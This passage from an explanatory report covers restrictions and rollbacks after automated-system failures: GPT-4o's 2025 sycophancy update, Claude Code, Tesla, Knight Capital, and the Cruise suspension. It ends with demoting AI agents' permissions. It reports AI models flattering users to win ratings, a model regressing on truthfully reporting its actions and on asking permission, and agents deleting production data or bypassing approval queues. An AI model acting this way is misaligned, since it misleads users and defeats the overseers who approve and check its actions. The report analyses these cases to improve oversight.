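If a restriction misses the cause, the same kind of incident keeps happening in the uses the operator still permits, as it did in Atlanta. A single such incident is strong evidence that the restriction missed the cause if the operator expected the restriction to make the failure impossible, but much weaker evidence if the operator only expected failures to become rarer.

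The operator then has to find out whether the restriction was too small or applied to the wrong condition. Suppose a self-driving car fails to stop for floodwater because its cameras work poorly in the dark, but its operator blames speed. The operator might stop using roads with a 40 mph limit, then those with a 30 mph limit, and still have accidents on slow streets at night. Each step would also rule out more safe daytime driving.

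An excessive restriction is harder to notice, because nobody reports a safe trip that never took place. To find the loss, the operator has to count the blocked trips or requests and check a sample of them. For flood limits, it could compare the hours when it kept cars off a road with the hours when the road had water on it. If the road was dry in 95 of 100 blocked hours, a more precise signal could restore most of the service. Without one, the other five hours might justify the whole restriction, since a passenger could drown if the car entered deep water.

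| What is known about the cause | Cut that suits it | Sign that it should be wider | Sign that it could be narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, and the failure could kill or seriously injure someone | Suspend the task wherever the same software performs it | A similar failure occurs in a task that is still running | The failures share a condition that the operator can detect in time |
| Nothing yet, and the failure is mild and easy to undo | Lower the volume, or have a person check the results | Cases become more frequent or more serious | Checkers find no more cases in a period when they would have expected several |
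| The fault appears in certain weather or places | Exclude them, with a margin for late warnings | An incident happens before the warning arrives | Most of the blocked hours turn out to have been safe, and a better signal exists |
| The fault lies in one feature | Switch off that feature | Other features with the same model or tuning show the fault | Engineers can reliably separate the bad requests from the rest |
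| The harm falls on one group of users | Withdraw the suspected activity from that group | Members of the group come to harm through what they may still do, or other users show the same harm | Evidence ties the harm to a smaller part of the activity |
| The fault arrived with an update | Return to the earlier version | The earlier version fails in the same way | Tests trace the fault to one part of the update that engineers can remove |

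## Returning to an earlier version of a model

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model may be riskier than it seems. It can look like the safest restriction because the operator has already run that version without a scandal, but a rollback restores only the operator's own software. The users, their data and the programs around the model may all have changed since, and the earlier version may never have been tested for the newly discovered fault.

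### What a rollback replaces

An AI product has several parts, and the operator can usually return each of them to an earlier state without touching the rest.

- The weights. Replacing them replaces the model itself.
- The system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It is only text, so an operator can change it quickly.
- The filters on requests and answers.
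- The routing, meaning the rules that send each request to a particular model or version.
- The retrieval data, which are the documents that the system searches for material to use in its answers.
- The settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

Restoring last month's weights won't fix a fault in the prompt. A partial rollback can also produce a combination that nobody has run before. Suppose engineers wrote this month's prompt to restrain a gushing model. If they restore the more reserved earlier model but forget to change the prompt back, users may find the result cold.

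The operator also loses the update's improvements. If the newer version had blocked a way around the safety filters, going back reopens it, and by then more people may know about it.

### What stays changed

Some effects of the newer version remain after the operator has removed it.

| What remains | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversations | The earlier model continues a chat in which the newer one praised a reckless plan | Suggest a fresh conversation and explain why |
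| Saved memories | The chatbot has noted that a user is a gifted investor | Review the memories saved while the faulty version ran |
| Cached outputs | A website still shows a wrong answer that it stored last week | Clear the stored answers and warn whoever relied on them |
| Actions already taken | An agent has sent an e-mail or sold shares | Cancel or compensate for them one by one |
| Software adapted to the newer version | A customer's program expects answers in the new format | Test that program with the earlier version before switching |
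| Users' habits | A driver who has had several false alarms ignores a real one | Tell users what changed, and when |

Conversations and memories matter most for chatbots because the model reads them before it answers. The earlier version may pick up the later version's tone from the user's chat history.

Software that other companies build on a model can change without any action on their part. According to The Decoder, the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which developers use to call an OpenAI model, always points to the most recent ChatGPT model. A program that used this name in April 2025 probably switched to a badly flawed update and back to an earlier version a few days later, possibly without its developer noticing.

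### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

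To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but the company didn't report an experiment that separated the causes. It had also seen memory make sycophancy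 worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who still have the old one, the small group with the update seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI required for deployment tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for model behaviour.

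Another reason the A/B test was a poor safeguard is that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update's new reward signal also used. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings by pleasing users could be expected to do well on a test that counted those ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been explicitly asked to test for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a somewhat harsher account, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised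 concerns, but others overruled it when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

The release and its reversal took less than a week.

1. On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout. It finished on Friday.
2. Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and user feedback. The update had already reached everyone by then, so this watch could shorten the harm but couldn't confine it to a small group.
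3. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it credits with quickly reducing much of the harm.
4. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults.

Changing the prompt first was sensible because it was faster than replacing the model. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a review of the memories or conversations that the faulty version left behind.

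OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy during its deployment process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, broaden its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

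Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now acts on a model's behaviour before launch. In September 2026 it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that in its view "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. When a company catches a regression before release, there are no memories or habits to undo afterwards.

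### Was the restored version safe?

OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but neither of its accounts includes a measurement of that version's sycophancy. There was reason to want one, because signs of trouble had appeared before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first came in March, when the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling e-mails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. Those people may even have been using the version that OpenAI later restored.

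Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, tested ChatGPT for sycophancy after the rollback and published the results in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), six days after the company's longer account. In the post's subtitle, as listed in the *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory* on Gwern's website, Adler called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "We're a long way from making AI behave," which suggests that the rollback had not cleanly fixed the problem. Adler thought OpenAI should certainly have had a test for sycophancy, but also asked what such a test would have shown.

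Adler's results are evidence against treating an old version as safe by default. They don't show that the rollback was a mistake, since the restored model could behave oddly and still be much better than the one it replaced. In an emergency, an improvement is a good enough reason to switch models, but it isn't enough to declare the problem over.

A quick check can easily miss a problem that remains. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god, and it replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity. But a model that still flattered users absurdly in response to one question in five would pass a one-question test 80% of the time, and a test of ten unrelated questions 11% of the time. Sycophancy is especially hard to test because the model's answer can depend on small differences in how the user words the question, as Fortune (2025)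 reported.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, all in the product around the model.

| Change | Released | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how much the model reasons | March 4 | April 7, by restoring a higher default | Shorter waits, but users found the agent less intelligent |
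| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10, by repairing a bug | The agent seemed forgetful and repeated itself |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of messages | April 16 | April 20, by removing the line | Worse code |

The faults did not affect Anthropic's interface for outside developers or the underlying models. Going back to an older model would not have fixed the third fault, the prompt line, because the line also applied to the previous model, Opus 4.6. A user might well have blamed the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, because Anthropic released it together with the line and it was wordier than Opus 4.6.

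The overlapping dates could also have made a successful rollback look like a failure. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on April 7, the second fault was still active. Anyone who tested the rollback in a session that had been idle for over an hour could still have found the agent forgetful, and might have concluded that the setting had never been the problem. The company admits that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and that its own evaluations didn't reproduce the faults at first.

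Anthropic handled the prompt line more rigorously, because it had a measurement linking the line to the failure before removing it. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the line before its release. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

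Anthropic believes that the second fault also used up customers' allowances faster than normal. Fixing the fault didn't restore those allowances, so on April 23 the company reset usage limits for all subscribers. It couldn't undo the code that users had written with the impaired agent, and that code presumably remained in their projects.

### Tesla's withdrawal of a driver-assistance release

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent new software to owners testing its Full Self-Driving beta, a system that assists a human driver. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking for no reason. Tesla's account appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

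Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the car to the nearest available earlier version, or did both. Claims Journal (2021) quotes NHTSA as saying that Tesla "uninstalled" the release, although Tesla didn't do the same thing to every car. A Reuters story carried by NDTV (2021) reports that some owners lost the beta software entirely.

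Switching off emergency braking prevented the false stops, but it also left drivers without automatic braking if they failed to notice a real obstacle. This was probably reasonable for a day, since a car that brakes suddenly in traffic risks being hit from behind, but it would have been much harder to defend for a month.

By Sunday evening engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. When a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips failed to communicate properly. The software that interpreted the camera images then ran irregularly and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Tesla tested a corrected version overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on in cars that had installed it. By October 29 all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

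The rollback lasted about a day, until the new version was ready. Tesla could trust the earlier software because it had traced the fault to something the October release introduced. To confirm this with a test, Tesla would have had to wake a car from standby, since an ordinary drive might never have triggered the fault.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. During that time, its technicians removed new code from seven servers, which made things worse. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

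The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete. Nobody tested the function afterwards, so the company didn't find out that it could no longer stop.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange by writing code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, or order marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight, and Knight didn't require a second person to check. Installing it in stages offered little protection because orders using the flag didn't start until August 1.

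On that day seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent out small orders without stopping. While trading continued, staff trying to find the cause removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The flagged orders that kept arriving then started Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight spread these orders evenly across its servers, the share that triggered the fault rose from one in eight to all of them.

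Knight restored the old code exactly as it had been in July, when it did no harm, but did not restore the inputs that went with it. By August, incoming orders carried a flag that meant one thing to the new code and another to the old. The eighth server was already running the old code on these orders, but nobody had yet worked out that this was causing the problem they saw.

The 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Changing the software could not cancel these trades, and the loss came from the shares Knight had bought and sold by mistake. The SEC gives no separate figure for the damage the rollback caused. It faults Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have been the better first step because it would have stopped further trades whatever the cause.

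From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### The test a rollback must pass

Before treating a rollback as a remedy, an operator should test the earlier version, under current conditions, for the failure that prompted the rollback.

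1. Collect cases of the failure from the incident itself, and vary their wording or circumstances.
2. Run them on the faulty version. If it passes, the test doesn't detect the fault and the operator needs a different one. OpenAI's offline evaluations in April 2025 would have failed this step.
3. Run the same cases on the earlier version with the prompt, memories, tools, documents and incoming data that it will meet now. For a chatbot, this means testing in the app that people use, because a test through the developers' interface may leave out the app's instructions and the users' memories.
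4. Compare the result with a limit set in advance, as well as with the faulty version.
5. Check for old faults that the newer version had repaired.

The fourth step keeps an operator from mistaking an improvement for a solution. Suppose a faulty chatbot endorses a dangerous plan in 120 of 1,000 test conversations, and its predecessor does so in 40. The rollback has cut these endorsements by two thirds, but if the operator had set a limit of 10, the earlier version fails too. With 1,000 conversations, the earlier version's true rate is probably between 3% and 5%, so chance doesn't explain why it exceeded the 1% limit.

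An operator often can't finish such a test while people are being harmed, but it can still run the earlier version as a canary release for a few minutes before switching everyone to it. If even that would be too dangerous, as it was at Knight, the operator should stop the affected task first. It can run the full test within days, and until then it should describe the rollback to users and regulators as temporary.

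If the earlier version fails the test, the operator may still prefer to keep it running, but then has to further restrict the feature or the users concerned. A passing result can also go out of date. If a chatbot's users switch on a new memory feature, for example, or a customer connects it to a payment system, the operator has to run the test again.

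## Restricting and suspending driverless car permits

Operators imposed most of the restrictions described so far and could lift them on their own judgment. When a regulator restricts or suspends a permit, the operator has to satisfy the regulator as well. California's DMV rewrote its procedure for restricting and suspending driverless permits in April 2026. The DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits under the older procedure in 2023, and Cruise never got them back.

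### How the DMV cuts a permit

A company needs a testing permit to try out self-driving cars on California's roads and a deployment permit to run them outside a testing programme. Under the 2026 rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke a deployment permit. Section 228.22 covers restrictions, which are for problems that don't call for a full suspension or revocation. The DMV may

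- reduce the number of cars, across the whole service or in one area
- shrink the operational design domain, for example by area, type of road or weather
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support worker in the car.

The DMV can also impose restrictions that are not on this list. In an article on the draft rules, Mondaq described these partial measures as broadening the department's discretion, which had previously been mainly to suspend or revoke permits.

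The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but section 228.24 lists grounds for acting immediately. The table compares the main grounds.

| Concern | Grounds for action after 30 days' notice | Grounds for immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Danger on the road | An unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death | An imminent hazard |
| Information | Incorrect or misleading information in any submission, or no timely answer to a request | Misrepresented information about the safety of the driving system, or driving functions missing from the application |
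| Federal safety rules | – | An open recall of the driving system, or a federal finding that it disables required safety equipment |
| Licences and money | Too little insurance or other financial cover | A suspended or revoked vehicle manufacturer's licence |

The old rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if it judged from the cars' performance that they weren't safe. The new grounds for immediate suspension include an imminent hazard, which is a stricter test, but nothing equivalent to the old one. If a car poses an unreasonable risk but not an imminent hazard, the DMV may now have to wait 30 days to suspend the permit, unless another ground for immediate suspension applies.

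Allowing the DMV to suspend cars over a recall gives manufacturers a reason to delay reporting defects. A manufacturer that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day, so reporting a defect in its driving system also gives the DMV grounds to suspend the affected cars. The suspension can cover only the recalled cars, but that may be the whole fleet if every robotaxi runs the same software. The rule doesn't require the DMV to suspend them, which seems right because automatic suspension would punish companies for reporting early.

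A manufacturer can ask for a hearing, which the DMV's director or a department employee conducts. If the manufacturer has had 30 days' notice and asks within ten days, the DMV holds the hearing before the order takes effect and must postpone the order if it hasn't reached a decision by the effective date. If the order took effect immediately, the manufacturer has five days to ask, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. In the meantime, the cars stay off the road or within the narrower limits.

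The hearing covers only the grounds listed in section 228.24. A company can use it to argue that the DMV was wrong to act, but it isn't designed for one that accepts the original decision and believes it has since fixed the fault.

### The standard for lifting a restriction

To have a restriction lifted, a manufacturer submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The standard for ending a suspension or revocation is similar. Neither standard specifies a number of miles, tests or weeks, or sets a deadline for the DMV to respond.

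The rules are much more specific about what a company must do to start or expand a service. The table lists the requirements for ordinary light vehicles.

| What the company wants | Required road testing | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A first deployment permit for driverless cars | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without | A safety case, plus data on matters such as collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars |
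| A wider permit, for example to add freeways | 25,000 miles | An updated safety case |
| An end to a restriction | No set mileage | Data describing how the company has addressed the deficiencies |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In California it has to cover hardware and software failures, the limits of the system's intended functions, AI-specific risks, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operations.

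This means that a company that has never used freeways must drive 25,000 test miles before it can add them to its permit, but, oddly, a company that lost permission to use freeways after a dangerous failure there has no fixed distance to drive. The DMV might require far more than 25,000 miles from that company, or far less.

There is a good argument for not setting a required mileage, because total mileage is a poor test of whether a company has repaired a particular fault. If a fault appears once per million miles on average, a car that still has it will drive 50,000 miles without the fault appearing about 95% of the time. A few hundred well-chosen tests of the situation that caused the failure would be more informative, and the tests needed will differ from one failure to the next. A fixed mileage could also become a target that a company reaches without anyone asking what it has learned.

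But an open-ended standard makes it hard for a company to plan and for outsiders to check whether the DMV treats two companies alike. It also makes officials easier to pressure, since they have no published threshold to cite when a company insists it has done enough. The DMV could solve most of these problems without changing the rules. Each restriction order, or a supplement issued once engineers know the cause, could name the tests for the failure that prompted it and the results needed to pass.

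The new wording may also be weaker than the old, though the DMV can probably still insist on proof that a company has addressed its deficiencies. The earlier rule for testing permits, *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, barred a company from testing on public roads until the DMV had verified that it had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The 2026 rule for deployment permits requires the DMV to verify that the manufacturer "has described how" it addressed them, so, read literally, a good description might be enough. However, the rule's next sentence lets the DMV lift the order only if it is satisfied that the company has actually addressed the deficiencies.

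The DMV made a similar choice for safety cases. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". This saves manufacturers and the DMV a lot of work if the DMV can trust the description, but the agency decided that it could not trust Cruise.

### Cruise's fleet reduction of August 2023

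On the night of August 17, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then halved its active fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

Hull (2023) reported that Californian officials had ordered the cut, but the DMV wrote in a statement quoted by InsideEVs that it had "requested" the cut and Cruise had agreed. The DMV may have used the milder word because the rules at the time lacked the present list of partial restrictions. Cruise still had a strong reason to agree, because the DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits after an investigation, according to Firehouse's *Boost in Crashes Involving Driverless Cabs Has CA Officials Applying Brakes* (2023).

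The reduction was to last until the DMV had finished investigating and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions to improve road safety". Like the later rules, this condition set no numerical threshold. Cruise defended its record by pointing out that its cars had interacted with emergency vehicles 168,000 times in seven months. Halving the fleet should reduce the number of these encounters, but it wouldn't obviously make any one of them safer. It also couldn't remove a fault, which nobody had noticed yet, in the software that controlled what Cruise's cars did after a collision.

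### The crash of October 2, 2023

About six weeks later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her at about 19 mph. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which later filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either.

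The car then began to pull over, and this action led to the suspension. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and so classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

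The car therefore stopped briefly and then drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. It stopped for good only because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The car never classified or tracked her as a pedestrian after the impact. According to Cruise's own summary, a mapping error also contributed, in that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

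### The two grounds for suspension

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, effective immediately. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds, either of which would have been enough under the rules.

One was the cars' performance. The car had increased the risk of further injury by driving on with a person underneath, and the DMV concluded that Cruise's cars might not be able to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians.

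The other was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company met the DMV and the highway patrol on October 3, the day after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

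In a second order that day, California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver. The car in the crash had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might also be unable to respond safely. This was sensible, because the permit a car operates under doesn't affect how its software reacts to a collision.

According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV set no end date for the suspensions and let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Both orders were suspensions, although Fortune (2024) reported that the DMV had revoked Cruise's licence. Within days Cruise also paused its driverless cars in every other market, and it later stopped its supervised and manual driving.

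### What the outside law firm found

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. In its report, which is part of Cruise's filing, the firm harshly criticized the company's leaders but rejected the idea of a cover-up.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the October 3 meetings with regulators. The company planned to play the full 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and explain the dragging if anyone asked. In the meeting with the DMV, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car, rather than the Nissan, for the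 first collision.

Cruise's conduct later the same day supports this account. It showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical trouble. They noticed the second movement, asked to see it again and got honest answers. Cruise would have been foolish to show the city the dragging if it was trying to hide it from the state.

A bad internet connection can't explain why Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on October 3 and October 11 also left out the dragging. On October 19, the company sent written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services. The answers described the car pulling over but didn't mention that the woman was underneath it, although Cruise enclosed the full video.

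Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it was investigating and didn't interview any regulators. A forensic review couldn't determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, which is weaker than finding that there was none. In a November 2024 deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

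### What Cruise had to show to return

The suspension order required Cruise to show that it had taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies. The DMV also sent questions that Cruise had to answer before it would consider reinstatement. A footnote in the law firm's report summarises the questions.

- The car: a root cause analysis of the crash, the changes Cruise had made and how it had tested them, and a full analysis of whether driving on after the first stop was an unreasonable risk.
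- Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users: changes to safety procedures and to the analysis of hazards, with updated training.
- Disclosure: a detailed explanation of why Cruise hadn't shared complete and unedited data at first, and any new procedures for doing so.
- Cross-checking: everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation.

The list is far more specific than the regulation and is a useful model for other regulators. Asking for NHTSA's material was especially clever, because it let the DMV compare what Cruise had told the two agencies. But the questions, as summarised, included no standard for judging the answers, so Cruise could not tell from them which answers would be good enough.

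On November 2, Cruise filed a recall of all 950 of its driving systems to update their software. Cruise said the update would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision, and promised to install it before any driverless car returned to the road.

To improve disclosure, Cruise mostly changed its staff. Its chief executive and senior members of the legal, government affairs and safety teams left, and it created the post of chief safety officer. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. Until then, a paralegal had been mainly responsible for preparing Cruise's reports to NHTSA, with little oversight from the legal department.

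### Why withheld information calls for different evidence

A company can test a software fix by recreating the failure. Cruise's engineers could replay the sensor data from October 2, vary the pedestrian's position and speed, and count how often the car stayed stopped. If the DMV doubted the results, it could ask for more tests.

Withheld information is a wider problem, because the DMV depends on the company for nearly everything it knows about the cars. If Cruise might leave out an important fact about a crash, it might also leave one out of a test report. Some arithmetic shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a repaired car always produces a clean test report. Then

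chance that the fault remains after a clean report = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + 1 − p)

where p is the chance, before the test, that the fault remains, and c is the chance that a car with the fault still gets a clean report.

In a hypothetical case, the DMV thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault remains, and the tests would expose it 90% of the time. If the company always reports failures, the chance of a clean report when the fault remains (c) is 10%, and a clean report reduces the chance that the fault remains to 9%. If the company would omit a failure half the time, c rises to 55%, and a clean report reduces the chance that the fault remains only to 35%.

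More testing by the unreliable company hardly helps. If tests are so thorough that they are certain to reveal the fault if it remains, a clean report from the honest company proves that the repair worked. After a clean report from the unreliable company, there is still a 33% chance that the fault remains, because the company may have seen the failure and not reported it. The DMV would learn more from raw data, or from tests that someone else runs.

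After a finding of withheld information, a regulator therefore needs evidence about the company's reporting as well as its cars. It could

1. compare a sample of the company's past crash reports with the cars' original recordings
2. require the company to send every regulator the same complete file
3. make a named executive responsible for each report
4. check new reports against police records, insurance claims or other outside sources.

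The first three can be in place before the cars return. The last can build up only as there are new incidents to report, and some of it has to wait until the company is driving again. This is a reason to begin with a small, supervised fleet even if the software repair seems perfect. Such checks are still needed after the company's leaders are replaced, because replacing them shows that the owner took the failure seriously but doesn't show that the next report will be complete.

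Whether the omission was deliberate also matters, mainly for choosing a remedy. Training and clearer responsibilities might be enough for a company that misunderstood its duties, but they would do little to stop one that chose to hide something. In that case, a regulator would want data that the company can't edit. If the regulator can't tell whether the omission was deliberate, it should plan as if it was.

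### What other regulators' demands add

The federal settlement with Cruise dealt almost entirely with reporting. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first two crash reports. Cruise had also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four, all of which covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries. A regulator should want this kind of check on past reports, although Cruise carried it out itself.

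The order required a corrective action plan for crash reporting within 60 days. Cruise also had to meet NHTSA every quarter and report every 90 days on

- how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each zip code, with or without a safety operator
- material changes to the driving software
- traffic violations, including ones that Cruise had observed but the police hadn't cited
- its safety benchmarks for maintaining or expanding operations, and any that would require it to cut them back.

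These duties were to last two years, and NHTSA could extend them by one. The benchmarks for cutting back made Cruise consider in advance what should trigger the next restriction. Cruise chose the benchmarks, but it had to agree with NHTSA on the safety measures it would report.

California kept Cruise's driverless cars off its roads until the company could satisfy the DMV, but did not specify any duties for the company after that. NHTSA's settlement set no condition for returning, but required close reporting while it was in effect. When a regulator finds that a company withheld information, it would make sense to combine the two approaches by setting a condition the company must meet before it returns, then checking it more closely for a fixed period.

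Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, lost two California permits for different reasons. The DMV suspended its driverless testing permit in 2021 after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. In 2022 the DMV revoked its permit to test with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' records. The same sentence about "appropriate action" governed the return of both permits. Regaining the first would mean repairing the driving system. How well the software drove would have been irrelevant to the second, for which Pony.ai needed a reliable way of checking its staff.

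Cruise began returning to the roads of Phoenix, Dallas and Houston in 2024. At first people drove the cars by hand, and later the software drove with a safety driver behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California, so the DMV never had to make public what it would have required to restore them.

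## Reducing and restoring the permissions of AI agents

Software agents generally work without a permit like the one California issues for driverless cars. An agent's operator controls what it may do through settings and passwords. The operator can cut the agent's permissions within minutes after an incident, but can restore them just as quickly without showing anyone any evidence.

### Permission levels

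In practice, agents have four main levels of permission. An agent may only read, propose a change that a person then carries out, act once a person has approved, or act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may often stop to ask for advice. After an incident, whoever runs the agent can therefore take away some tools, require approval for using others, or do both.

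A single level for the whole agent is usually too crude, so it is better to set one for each action class (a group of actions with similar consequences) and environment. The table shows the levels for a hypothetical coding agent before and after it damages a production database, the live one customers use.

| Action | Environment | Before the incident | After the demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and error logs | All | Alone | Alone |
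| Edit code | Test | Alone | Alone |
| Change or delete data | Test copy | Alone | Alone |
| Read customer data | Production | Alone | Alone, with a read-only password |
| Release code | Production | With approval | Propose only |
| Change or delete data | Production | With approval, according to the written policy | Propose only |
| Delete backups | Production | Never, according to the written policy | No access |

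The company's policy already required approval for deletions, but the agent's password allowed it to delete anything, including the backups. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar gap in the author's own system. The system had a queue where an agent's actions were supposed to wait for a person, but an audit found ways around it, including scripts that let actions through when a required component was missing. Jarmak also points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's abilities. An operator that responds to a deletion by adding "never delete production data" to the instructions hasn't reduced the agent's permissions.

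A real demotion would go roughly as follows.

1. Replace the agent's production password with one that can only read.
2. Stop its running tasks, and cancel any approvals it has received but not yet used.
3. Move the backups to an account that the agent can't reach.
4. Make the same changes for other agents with the same model and access.
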